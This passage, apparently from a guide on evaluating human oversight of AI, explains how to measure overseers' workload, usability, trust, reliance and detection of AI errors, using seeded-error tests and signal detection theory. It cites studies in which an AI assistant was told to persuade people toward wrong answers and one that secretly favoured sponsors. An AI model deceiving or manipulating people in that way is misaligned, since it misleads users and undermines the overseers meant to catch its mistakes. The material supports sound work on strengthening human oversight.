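One objection is that the six scales overlap. In Hart and Staveland's validation study, ratings of mental demand and effort correlated at 0.76, where 1 is a perfect correlation. If the scales measure much the same thing, a single question might do. Hart replies that they correlate because they measure aspects of the same underlying entity. Hertzum (2022), in *Associations among workload dimensions, performance, and situational characteristics*, reviewed 384 papers and found the scales associated but somewhat independent. This supports keeping them separate, at least when the purpose is to find out what to fix. Someone who wants to drop a scale, such as physical demand for desk work, should test the shorter version first, as Mansikka and Virtanen (2026) set out to do for pilots in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*.

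*The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* raises a harder objection, to the arithmetic behind both ways of combining the ratings. Averaging assumes that the step from 20 to 40 is as large as the step from 60 to 80, and that ten points of frustration equal ten points of time pressure. Nobody has shown either. Hart and Staveland conceded that their numbers might not have equal intervals, but argued that the scores reliably rose when they made tasks harder. That is a reasonable defence of the score as a practical signal, but it does not justify calling a score of 70 twice the workload of 35. The objection is another reason to look at the separate scales.

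The original validation was also small, with six men performing 13 laboratory tasks. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), a university's catalogue entry on the questionnaire, criticizes the 1986 source it reviewed for reporting neither a measure of reliability nor a test of how the items group together. Hart and Staveland's chapter does give some evidence of reliability, since they repeated a set of ratings after four weeks and found a correlation of 0.83 between the two rounds.

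### Other ways to measure workload

In the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT), people rate time load, mental effort and psychological stress as low, medium or high. Before the study, each person ranks all 27 possible combinations of these ratings by how much workload they represent, and the analyst uses this ranking to convert later ratings into a score. There is better reason to treat SWAT scores as having equal intervals than NASA-TLX scores, which partly addresses the arithmetical objection. Hart and Staveland criticised SWAT for its long sorting task, its three coarse levels and large differences between raters, but they had developed NASA-TLX, a competing scale.

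The educational psychologist Fred Paas devised a much shorter scale. People answer one question, rating how much mental effort they invested on nine points from "very, very low" to "very, very high".

| Method | What it detects | Cost | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | Felt workload and its sources | One to three minutes per person | Short pause after a task |
| SWAT | Felt time load, effort and stress | Ranking 27 combinations, then special analysis | Short pause after a task |
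| Paas scale | Felt mental effort, but not its source | A few seconds | Very little |
| Secondary task | Attention left over from the main task | Setting up and practising a second task | High, since it adds work |
| Pupil size and heart rate | Bodily changes from moment to moment | Sensors and expert analysis | Moderate |
| Logged time per case | Time spent, across every case | Low if the software already records it | None, though staff may feel watched |

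In a secondary-task test, the official might press a key whenever a tone sounds while reviewing files. Slower responses suggest that the files are taking up more of the official's attention. Kuo and colleagues point out that the extra task can itself increase the workload, so the method suits trials of a new screen better than live decisions about people's money. They also find no agreement on which bodily signals measure workload most reliably. Pupils react to light as well as mental effort, and heart rate rises with physical activity, so these methods work best in a controlled room.

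Logged time takes little effort to collect and covers everyone, but it is easy to misread. Six minutes on a file may mean that the official read the payslips carefully, or that the file stayed open during a phone call. When the average falls from ten minutes to six, the official may have become more skilled or may have stopped checking. Recording which documents the official opened helps, and richer data from the software may make it possible to estimate workload without asking anyone.

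### When one measure is not enough

Workload scores can stay flat while the work changes. Hart and Staveland explain that people under pressure may drop parts of the task or lower their standards, which keeps the workload they feel at a bearable level. Suppose the benefits office raises the daily caseload from forty files to fifty and the average raw score stays at 55. If the log shows that officials used to open the payslips in nine out of ten flagged files and now open them in six out of ten, they are handling the extra files by checking less. A manager who looked only at the questionnaire scores might conclude that the staff had time to spare.

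Performance can also improve without a change in workload scores. *Association of Data Integration Technologies With Intensive Care Clinician Performance* (Lin, Trbovich and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 studies of displays that bring together data on intensive-care patients. Seven compared NASA-TLX scores, and in four of those the new display did not significantly change the scores. In three of those four, clinicians still made more accurate decisions with the new display. A hospital that relied only on workload scores might have rejected a useful tool.

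Performance can also stay flat while workload rises, because people work harder to keep up. To catch this before tired overseers start to miss things, an evaluator should combine a questionnaire with some record of what overseers check whenever the caseload, the AI or the procedure changes. This need not take long. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis*, Wang, Karwankar and colleagues (2026) collected system logs, questionnaires after each task and observers' notes from 18 people using an AI tool, in sessions of about 45 minutes. For routine use, a sensible minimum would be monthly raw NASA-TLX ratings and a log of opened documents, with seeded errors to test whether opening the documents helps overseers find mistakes.

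### A 40-point fall in the emergency department

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) followed the introduction of an AI system in 14 US emergency departments. The system listens to the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the medical note, which the clinician must then check, edit and sign. The average score on a workload questionnaire fell from 72.1 two weeks before the introduction to 31.9 eight weeks after it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 30 to 50 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

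But only 25 of the 329 clinicians answered the first survey and 15 the second, and they were mostly different people. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not match the few who may have answered both. All 15 in the second group were active users of the AI system, although only about half of the clinicians used it. Perhaps those most tired of paperwork answered the first survey and those most pleased with the tool answered the second. The confidence interval does not account for this, because it covers random variation among the respondents and not the difference between them and the 300 or so colleagues who did not respond.

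The scores are also hard to compare with others. The researchers used a three-question version covering mental demand, temporal demand and effort, then multiplied the answers by five to convert them to a scale of 100. These three scales often get the highest ratings in desk-based and clinical work. The benefits official in the worked example would score 75 on this version but 55 on the raw version with all six scales.

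Other findings make a 40-point fall across the whole job hard to believe. The typical user had the AI draft only about one note in six. The hospitals introduced a new note template at the same time, which could have made everyone's work easier. Among 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without the AI, median editing time was about 19 minutes with it and 18 without. The AI could still have reduced their work, because editing time excludes composing a first draft, and clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in each AI-assisted note. But the editing times suggest that checking and finishing the AI's draft was no quicker than finishing one's own note.

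Kashiouris and colleagues call the workload result "suggestive rather than definitive", which is fair. They add that the AI may replace writing with looking for subtle mistakes. They did not measure the accuracy of the notes, so lower workload could have come from good drafts or from light checking. Every clinician who used the AI also wrote ordinary notes, so a stronger design would have asked each of them to rate one note of each kind at the end of a shift, using a private code to link their answers over time.

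### Forecasting scores with simulated people

Because questionnaires take people's time, Kuo and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could predict the scores. They assigned each of 162 people to draft emails, shop on a mock website or solve a mystery with a chatbot. Everyone did three versions of their task: a simple baseline, one that was inherently more complex, and one made harder by bad design, such as product names that appeared only when the cursor passed over a picture. An agent based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then produced its own NASA-TLX ratings.

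The researchers tried four sets of instructions. The best results came when they told the agent to imagine being a person and had it do the task before rating it. In the chatbot task, its ratings then had a correlation of up to 0.834 with people's average ratings. This figure is less impressive than it looks because the calculation pooled all six scales, so the agent could gain some of the agreement just by rating physical demand low and mental demand high.

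The agent correctly rated both harder versions above the baseline in every task, but it put those two versions in the wrong order in two of the three tasks. On the website, people found bad design more demanding than added complexity, while the agent, which had overlooked the hidden product names, rated complexity higher. On the email task, the agent, Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 all reversed people's order, although the difference in people's ratings was small enough to be due to chance.

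The agent's absolute scores were sometimes far too low. Even with the best instructions, it gave the baseline email task about 10 out of 100, while people gave it 48. Kuo and colleagues reduced these gaps by adjusting the agent's scores to fit the human ones, but an office can do this only if it already has ratings from real people.

An office could use such a simulation to find obvious faults in a new review screen before asking officials to try it. It should not use one to choose between two redesigned screens, because the agent's ranking of these was unreliable. Kuo and colleagues do not propose the simulation as a replacement for studies with people. None of their tasks involved watching for rare errors, and the sessions averaged about half an hour or less. It is still unknown whether a simulated overseer would predict the boredom that the university tutors reported after six weeks.

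## Measuring usability, trust and reliance

Usability, trust and reliance need separate measures because a workload score does not show whether officials can carry out the procedure, or whether they are right to accept the AI's output. An official may find the work light, like the screen and trust the ranking, yet repeatedly approve wrong decisions.

### Testing the procedure with real tasks

Ease of use depends on the user and the task, so an evaluator should first decide who must be able to do what. An overseer should at least be able to find the evidence behind an output, overrule the AI, escalate a problem and stop the system.

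To test this in the benefits office, the evaluator needs officials who do the job and a copy of the software filled with invented claimants. The instructions should not give away the name of a button. "You have decided this flag is wrong. Make sure the applicant gets her money on Friday" is a better task than "Override the flag", which only tests whether the official can find the word "override". The evaluator decides beforehand what counts as success, then watches without helping. Eight officials might produce these (invented) results:

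| Task | Completed | Median time when completed | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the payslip that explains a flag | 8 of 8 | 1 min 40 s | Opening last year's payslip first |
| Overrule the flag so that the payment goes out | 6 of 8 | 5 min | Saving a reason but leaving the flag in place |
| Report three similar flags as a possible system fault | 3 of 8 | 7 min | Sending the report to the fraud team |
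| Stop the ranking for the whole office | 2 of 8 | 9 min | Closing one's own window |

The overall completion rate, 19 out of 32, would hide that these officials can do their everyday tasks but fail at the rare ones that matter most when the ranking goes wrong. The errors also differ in seriousness. An official who opens the wrong payslip notices and loses a few seconds, but one who closes a window may go home believing that the system has stopped.

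The evaluator should also check the next morning that each override survived the nightly run, because an official can complete every step on the screen without changing the payment. Since the instructions tell officials that the flag is wrong, this test only shows whether they can act on a mistake. Seeded errors can test whether they would notice one.

### The System Usability Scale

Completion, errors and time show how effectively and efficiently officials work. To measure the third part of usability, satisfaction, evaluators often use the System Usability Scale (SUS), which dates from 1986. People rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, so each earns the answer minus 1. The even-numbered ones are unfavourable and earn 5 minus the answer. Here is one official's questionnaire, with the statements shortened:

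| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
| 2. Needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. Easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. Would need technical help | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Functions fit together well | 4 | 3 |
| 6. Too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8. Cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9. Felt confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10. Had a lot to learn first | 2 | 3 |
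| Total | | 32 |

Multiplying 32 by 2.5 gives a score of 80, which is not a percentage. One person's score means little, so the office should average the scores of all its officials. Anyone who gives the same answer to all ten statements scores 50, which makes careless responses fairly easy to spot.

The usual benchmark for the System Usability Scale is an average of 68, with a standard deviation of 12.5. Hyzy, Bond and colleagues (2022), in *System Usability Scale Benchmarking for Digital Health Apps*, trace it to 446 studies and about 5,000 questionnaires. An office average of 80 would be about one standard deviation above it. But scores vary by type of product. Among the 117 health app scores that Hyzy and colleagues collected, physical activity apps averaged 83, while first aid and resuscitation apps averaged 61. The benchmark is therefore only a rough guide for an oversight screen, and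 the office's own score before a redesign is a better comparison.

Evaluators should tell people what "the system" means, because an official may like the screen but dislike the override form. The first statement, about wanting to use the system frequently, is also awkward for a compulsory procedure, since few people want to review benefit files more often.

None of the ten statements is about whether the person caught the AI's mistakes. A screen with a clear score and a large "agree" button is simple, consistent and quick to learn, so it may well get a SUS score of 80 from officials who never open a payslip. They may also feel very confident, because nobody has told them what they missed. A screen that makes them look at the payslip before they can agree might score lower but help them catch more errors. In a milder example, Faas and colleagues found that SUS answers from tutors overseeing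 the AI learning assistant tended to improve after the interface changes, though the tutors disagreed about how cumbersome the interface was and still doubted whether their comments mattered.

### Questionnaires about trust

Researchers most often measure trust in AI with a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The first five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and the other seven mostly express trust, such as "The system is dependable".

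Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because the two sets of ratings had an almost perfect negative correlation in their data. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this with 1,485 people who watched videos of a chatbot or a self-driving car that worked well or badly. The correlation was weaker, at −0.70, and a single score fitted the answers poorly. They recommend averaging the five distrust items and the seven trust items separately.

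Combining trust and distrust into one score can hide differences between users. Suppose an experienced official trusts the AI's flags about missing forms but not its flags about second jobs, and gives 5 to every item on the scale. A newcomer with no firm opinion gives 3 to the trust items and 2 to the distrust items. Reversing the distrust items and averaging all 12 gives the official 4.2 and the newcomer 4.3, although only the official knows where the AI fails. Scharowski and colleagues regard high trust combined with high distrust as perhaps the best state, provided each attaches to the right tasks. They concede that the items could also form two groups because people may simply respond differently to negative wording.

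Twelve items are too many for frequent use. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, cut the scale to three, again rated from 1 to 7 and averaged:

- "I am confident in the AI assistant."
- "The AI assistant is reliable."
- "I can trust the AI assistant."

The short version distinguished well between good and bad systems. People rated an assistant 5.2 on average after reading that it had recommended a suitable phone plan, compared with 2.7 when it had recommended a poor one. Scores also changed when the assistant had secretly favoured sponsors, even though none of the three items mentions honesty. But the short version has no distrust items, so it could not identify the experienced official above.

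Neither validation study measured behavior. Scharowski and colleagues showed participants videos, while McGrath and colleagues gave them short written stories and asked whether they would follow the system's recommendation. Trust scores predicted those intentions very well, which is unsurprising because participants rated "I can trust the AI assistant" only moments before rating their willingness to follow it.

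### Trust in the AI, the procedure and the employer

An official who gives the ranking 6 out of 7 may still expect reports about it to disappear, or expect to take the blame for its errors. Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, reviewed 40 studies, of which 15 defined trust, and no two used the same definition. One of those definitions, for patients using telemedicine, treats trust in the care organisation, the staff, the treatment and the technology as separate things that can differ in strength. The same separation makes sense for overseers, although it rests here on reasoning and not on a tested scale. The benefits office could add two statements to the three about the AI:

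- *Procedure:* "If I report a fault in the ranking, somebody will deal with it."
- *Employer:* "If I follow the procedure and still miss an error, my employer will treat me fairly."

A low answer to the second might explain behaviour that has nothing to do with the AI's quality. If managers question every override that turns out badly but never an agreement that does, agreeing is safer even for someone who thinks the ranking is poor. As with interviews, managers should not see individual answers, so someone outside the office should hold the codes that link the answers to other results.

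Surveys suggest that clinicians' hopes about workload influence how much they say they trust AI. Shamszare and Choudhury (2023), in *Clinicians' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 265 US health workers in 2021, over a third of them registered nurses. Those who expected AI to reduce their workload trusted it more, with a path coefficient (a standardised measure of association) of 0.66. They also favoured using AI in clinical decisions more, with a coefficient of 0.74. Once the analysis allowed for workload and perceived risk, trust had only a weak association with support for using AI in decisions (0.11), which could easily have been due to chance.

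However, only 17 per cent of respondents had used AI in their practice. The survey therefore mainly shows that people who expect AI to help them also think well of it, and the "decisions" were opinions about AI, not choices about patients. Respondents also worried about accountability and wanted rules for sharing responsibility between practitioners and AI. Mertz and colleagues include a study of a clinical decision tool in which higher cognitive workload went with lower trust, which is consistent with the survey. An office that introduces a tool and a heavier caseload in the same month may therefore have trouble interpreting its trust scores.

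### Judging first, then seeing the AI's output

To measure reliance, an evaluator has to know what the person would have decided alone. In the usual design, the person judges a case, sees the AI's output and then makes a final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this design in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed. Without the first judgement, the evaluator can't tell whether a person who agrees with a correct output followed the AI or already thought the same.

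Suppose an official reviews 200 old files whose correct outcomes are now known, and decides whether to pay or query each claim. The official and the AI agree on 140 files and disagree on 60. Because there are only two options, whenever they disagree, one is right and the other is wrong.

| First judgement | AI's output | Files | Official follows the AI | Official keeps own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
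| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The official switched to the AI's answer in 30 of the 40 files where the official was wrong and the AI was right. Researchers call this rate, 75 per cent, relative AI reliance. The official kept their own answer in 8 of the 20 files where they were right and the AI was wrong, which gives a relative self-reliance of 40 per cent. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas for both measures. The official accepted most good corrections but gave up too many correct judgements.

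The 40 per cent figure is based on only 20 files. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 61 per cent, so the office should not rank its officials on such a test. When the answer is an amount rather than a choice, researchers can use the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift towards the AI's answer. For example, an official who first estimates a claimant's monthly income at €1,000, sees the AI's estimate of €1,400 and settles on €1,300 has moved three quarters of the way towards the AI's answer.

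The design has two weaknesses for evaluating oversight. Both percentages leave out the 140 files on which the official and the AI agree, so if they are both wrong about six of those files, the errors affect neither figure. Making officials judge first also changes the job, and may make them think harder or be reluctant to give up their first answer. If the office normally shows the score first, a second group of officials should work that way, so that the evaluator can compare the accuracy of the two groups' final decisions.

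### What an override rate leaves out

In the example, the official rejected the AI's output in 18 of the 60 disagreements, 10 times wrongly and 8 times rightly. That is an override rate of 30 per cent. The same rate is compatible with very different results:

| Official's behaviour in the 60 disagreements | Override rate | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
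| As in the example | 30% | 8 | 10 | 38 |
| Every override right | 30% | 18 | 0 | 58 |
| Every override wrong | 30% | 0 | 18 | 22 |
| Always follows the AI | 0% | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The last row shows that an official who accepted everything would have made 40 correct decisions, two more than the official who used some judgement. The checking may still have been worthwhile, because the eight errors it caught may have been worse than the ten it introduced. Wrongly stopping a family's rent money, for example, does more harm than asking for one unnecessary document. But the office cannot compare the harm from these errors until it knows which overrides were right.

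The override rate also depends on the number of files the office divides by. An ordinary log doesn't record the official's first judgements, so the office would calculate 18 overrides in 200 files, or 9 per cent, if the official left the other 140 alone. A fall from 9 to 4 per cent over a year could mean that the AI has improved, that officials have stopped checking its output or that a new form has made overriding harder. Approval rates for AI agents are ambiguous in the same way.

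How often people reject wrong AI advice can be a misleading measure on its own. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, saw an AI's advice and decided again. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they kept that answer in 487 of the 569 cases where the advice was wrong (86 per cent), but switched in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where it was right (10 per cent). Overall, they rejected the AI's advice in 89 per cent of disagreements, and most of those rejections were mistakes.

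They apparently stuck to their first answer whether or not it was correct. The study also found very slightly stronger reliance on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but seeing the AI's advice raised average accuracy by only one percentage point. The dermatologists were experts, which is unusual in this literature. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, who may defer to an AI more readily.

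### Why trust and reliance diverge

The dermatologists' trust ratings explained only 5.8 per cent of the variation in how much they relied on the AI. Those who trusted it more were more likely to switch to its advice, both when it was right and when it was wrong. A campaign to raise officials' trust in the ranking could have the same effect, unless it also taught them which outputs to doubt.

People may also follow advice they distrust because they have nothing better. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions, discuss five of them with an AI assistant and then answer those five again. For some people, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. In one part of the study, people rated such an assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed it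 on 61 per cent of final questions. In two of the four experiments, the final question was the one each person had been least sure about. An official who does not know whether two payslips overlap may similarly accept a score from a system with a poor reputation.

People learned which assistant to follow only when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without it, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent. The participants in the first experiment were psychology students answering quiz questions, and the assistants were instructed to persuade them, which most decision tools are not. Still, overseers who rarely learn how their cases turned out are in much the same position as the group without feedback.

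Measuring behaviour can also show that people respond to an AI's quality when their trust ratings do not. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave people an aid for identifying colours. Its reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other. The groups' trust ratings did not differ, but their use of the aid followed its reliability.

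Convenience also affects how much people rely on AI. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students were sceptical of AI, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily because social barriers kept them from turning to human experts. A new official who is embarrassed to ask a team leader the same question twice could also rely on AI despite doubting it.

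Trust ratings can help explain why people rely on an AI, but they cannot establish that the reliance is appropriate. In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more followed its advice more often, with a moderate correlation of 0.43. But participants were grouped by the explanations they saw, and the correlation was negative within each group, so the overall figure is hard to interpret. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) separated several kinds of trust and found that only belief in the AI's competence predicted reliance.

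### Choosing and combining the measures

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Can overseers carry out each step? | Task-based test: completion, time and errors |
| Do they find the procedure easy to use? | SUS |
| What do they expect of the AI, the procedure and their employer? | Trust scale, with separate questions for each |
| Do they accept right corrections? | Share of cases in which they switch when they were wrong and the AI right |
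| Do they resist wrong outputs? | Share of cases in which they hold firm when they were right and the AI wrong |
| How often do they reject the AI's output? | Override rate |

An evaluator can use all of these measures with the same officials, but the order affects the answers. Officials should fill in the SUS straight after the practical tasks, before they discuss them with colleagues. They should answer the trust questions after the reliance test but before anyone shows them the correct outcomes, because an official who has just learned that the AI was wrong in 12 files they accepted will rate it differently. The evaluator can repeat the trust questions a few weeks later to see whether learning the outcomes had a lasting effect on the officials' trust.

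## Testing whether overseers catch errors

A review procedure can score well on workload and usability but catch few errors, and overseers' confidence can be just as misleading. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. They missed some because they ran only generic checks, and others because they misread evidence of the defect.

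To test whether overseers catch errors, an evaluator has to give them work that contains errors. The reliance test with old files does this in a special session, when officials know they are being watched, while a seeded-error test does it during an ordinary working day.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and empirical tests, which use a lot of resources. A checklist can confirm that the benefits official has an override button and a training certificate, but it can't show how many wrong flags the official lets through.

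### Projected bombs at the airport

Many airports already run seeded-error tests. Real bombs almost never turn up in hand luggage, so a system called threat image projection inserts pre-recorded X-ray pictures of bombs, guns and knives into some of the images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports one, the system reveals at once that the threat was fictional. It also records the share of projected threats that each screener catches. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

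Screeners at the European airport in that study caught 88 per cent of the projected threats. But when 51 of them rated 600 of the images, they judged 34 per cent unrealistic. Some objects seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others were in implausible places, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those projected into bags.

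Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the 88 per cent probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected images also do better in a certification test. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) cites a much worse result from an undercover operation, in which screeners missed over 70 per cent of mock weapons and explosives. The two tests differed in too many ways to compare directly, but an office should expect its own test to overstate how well overseers catch real errors if the seeded ones are easier to spot.

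### Designing a seeded-error test

The AI's own past mistakes are the best source of realistic errors. In the benefits office, these might include a final wage the system recorded as a second job, a payslip it attached to the wrong person, and a real second job it missed. Most of the errors should look like ordinary outputs until the official opens the right document. Before the test, an experienced colleague who is not taking part can try to pick the seeded files from a pile of real ones. If the colleague succeeds, the seeded files need to be more realistic.

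Seeded errors should be rare enough that the officials' work stays close to normal. Eight officials who each review forty files a day handle 6,400 in a month of twenty working days. If the AI is wrong in 2 per cent of those files, the officials already encounter 128 errors, and adding 20 seeded errors raises the rate only to 2.3 per cent. At ten and a half minutes per file, the 20 seeded files take three and a half hours of staff time, and the office should reduce the caseload to make up for it.

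Testing with invented claimants, rather than altering real applications, protects the public. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) took a similar approach in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service, under fictitious names and numbers. They kept the results out of the official records and revealed that a case was a test only if a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it. The benefits office would similarly need to stop test cases before its software wrote to an employer or issued a payment. Somebody should also check each evening that no invented claimant has reached the payment system.

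Staff should know that tests occur, roughly how often, and who will see the results, but not which files are seeded. Knowing this does not necessarily help them identify the seeded files. All 14 radiologists in the clinic had agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognising an inserted case.

The office should use the results to judge the procedure, not individual officials. Punishing officials for missed errors would spoil the test. An official who fears a reprimand can catch more seeded errors by overruling the AI more often, which harms applicants whose files were correct. Officials would also have a reason to warn each other about suspicious files. Airports take screeners off duty for low scores, but screeners see projected threats frequently, so an airport has far more results per person than the benefits office could collect. With 20 seeded files a month split among eight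 officials, each official would need eight months to see 20.

### Hits, false alarms and bias towards accepting

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs with signal detection theory, a standard way of describing how people tell a signal from noise. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrules, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that the overseer overrules. Neither rate means much without the other, because someone who overrules everything scores 100 per cent on both.

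*Sensitivity* is the overseer's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. (In medicine, the same word often means the hit rate.) *Bias* is the tendency to favour one answer, whatever the file contains. An overseer with a bias towards accepting needs strong evidence before overruling the AI. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) gives the usual formulas:

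- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)
- bias: *β* = exp(−0.5 × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)] × *d′*)

Here *z* converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A rate of 50 per cent gives 0, 60 per cent gives 0.25 and 3 per cent gives −1.88. An overseer with a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent therefore has a sensitivity of 2.13, where 0 means guessing. The bias is about 5.7, where values above 1 mean a tendency to accept. Because *z* is infinite for rates of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, analysts adjust these rates slightly, for example by entering 20 hits out of 20 as 19.5.

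Distinguishing sensitivity from bias helps identify the right remedy. Gaube and colleagues note that the perceived downsides of errors and of interventions influence how overseers interpret what they see. If officials let doubtful outputs pass because the override form is slow, training them to read payslips would not help much. Shortening the form would probably lead them to overrule more outputs, though that is not always an improvement.

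### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose the AI produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and the overseer has the rates just given and corrects every error they catch.

| | Outputs | Overruled | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Correct | 980 | 29 | 951 |

The overseer removes 12 errors, misses 8 and adds about 29. That leaves about 37 errors, compared with 20 if nobody had reviewed anything. The overseer is strongly biased towards accepting, but there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so even a small false-alarm rate adds more errors than the overseer removes.

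Review reduces the number of errors only if the overseer removes more than they add. With 12 hits, the false-alarm rate has to stay below 12 divided by 980, or about 1.2 per cent. The limit depends heavily on how good the AI is:

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Errors caught at a 60% hit rate | Highest false-alarm rate at which review still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 12 | 1.2% |
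| 5 | 3 | 0.3% |

If an office installs a more accurate system and keeps the same review step, the review may therefore start to do harm.

Suppose the office shortens its override form, and the hit rate rises to 70 per cent while the false-alarm rate rises to 5 per cent. Sensitivity has hardly changed, at 2.17, so the officials are no better at recognising errors, only more willing to overrule. They now catch 14 errors but add 49 by overruling correct outputs, which leaves 55 errors in total. A manager who saw only the results for seeded errors would see the higher hit rate but not the added errors.

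These counts weight all errors equally. With the original rates, the 12 corrections outweigh the 29 new errors if a missed error does at least two and a half times as much harm as a wrongful override. That is plausible if a missed error loses someone their rent money and a wrongful override leads to an unnecessary document request, but less so if both delay a payment by a week. The office should choose the weighting before the test, so that people aren't tempted to pick one that makes the results look good.

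### How much twenty seeded errors can show

An overseer who catches 12 of 20 seeded errors has an observed hit rate of 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 39 to 78 per cent, so the overseer might catch most errors or miss most of them. This interval uses the Wilson method, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) also applies to hit and false-alarm rates. With 54 hits in 90, the interval narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent, but at 20 seeded errors a month, the whole office would need four or five months to reach 90.

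Measuring the false-alarm rate takes even more cases because the rate is so small. If officials wrongly overrule 9 of 300 correct outputs, the observed rate is 3 per cent and the interval is about 1.6 to 5.6 per cent, which is just enough to conclude that they are above the 1.2 per cent limit. Instead of seeding 300 correct files, the office can ask a second expert to re-examine every real override for a month, without seeing who made it, and count how many of the overruled outputs were right. Dividing that count by the number of correct outputs in the month gives a good estimate, since nearly all the outputs are correct.

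### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7 per cent of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials, 16 per cent when they appeared in a tenth, and 30 per cent when they appeared in a hundredth.

Evans and colleagues found a similar difference among experts. When 50 cancer cases were mixed into ordinary clinical work, where about 1 case in 100 showed cancer, radiologists missed 30 per cent of them. Six of the radiologists later read the same 50 cases alongside 50 without cancer in one laboratory session, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those tumours were visible to people who expected to see some.

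The clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways besides rarity. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patient is real. This is reasonable, but it does not rule out interruptions or other pressures of clinical work. Either way, a training session in which every second file contains an error will probably make officials at the benefits office look better at catching errors than they are at work.

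Adding more seeded errors can improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one trial out of ten. Mixing 250 of these ordinary trials with 50 extra ones that all contained a T and gave immediate feedback raised detection in the ordinary trials. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra trials contained a T, they became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking suggested that the extra trials drew people's gaze towards shapes like the ones they had been finding.

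If the benefits office seeds only false second jobs, officials may become good at spotting only those, and their hit rate will then overstate how well they catch other errors. Seeding a mixture of errors that changes every few months reduces this risk. The office also has to choose between measuring how well officials catch errors and improving it. Becker and colleagues tripled the number of targets, which would badly distort a measurement of normal work, but 20 seeded files among 6,400 are probably too few to make officials more attentive.

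### Time on task

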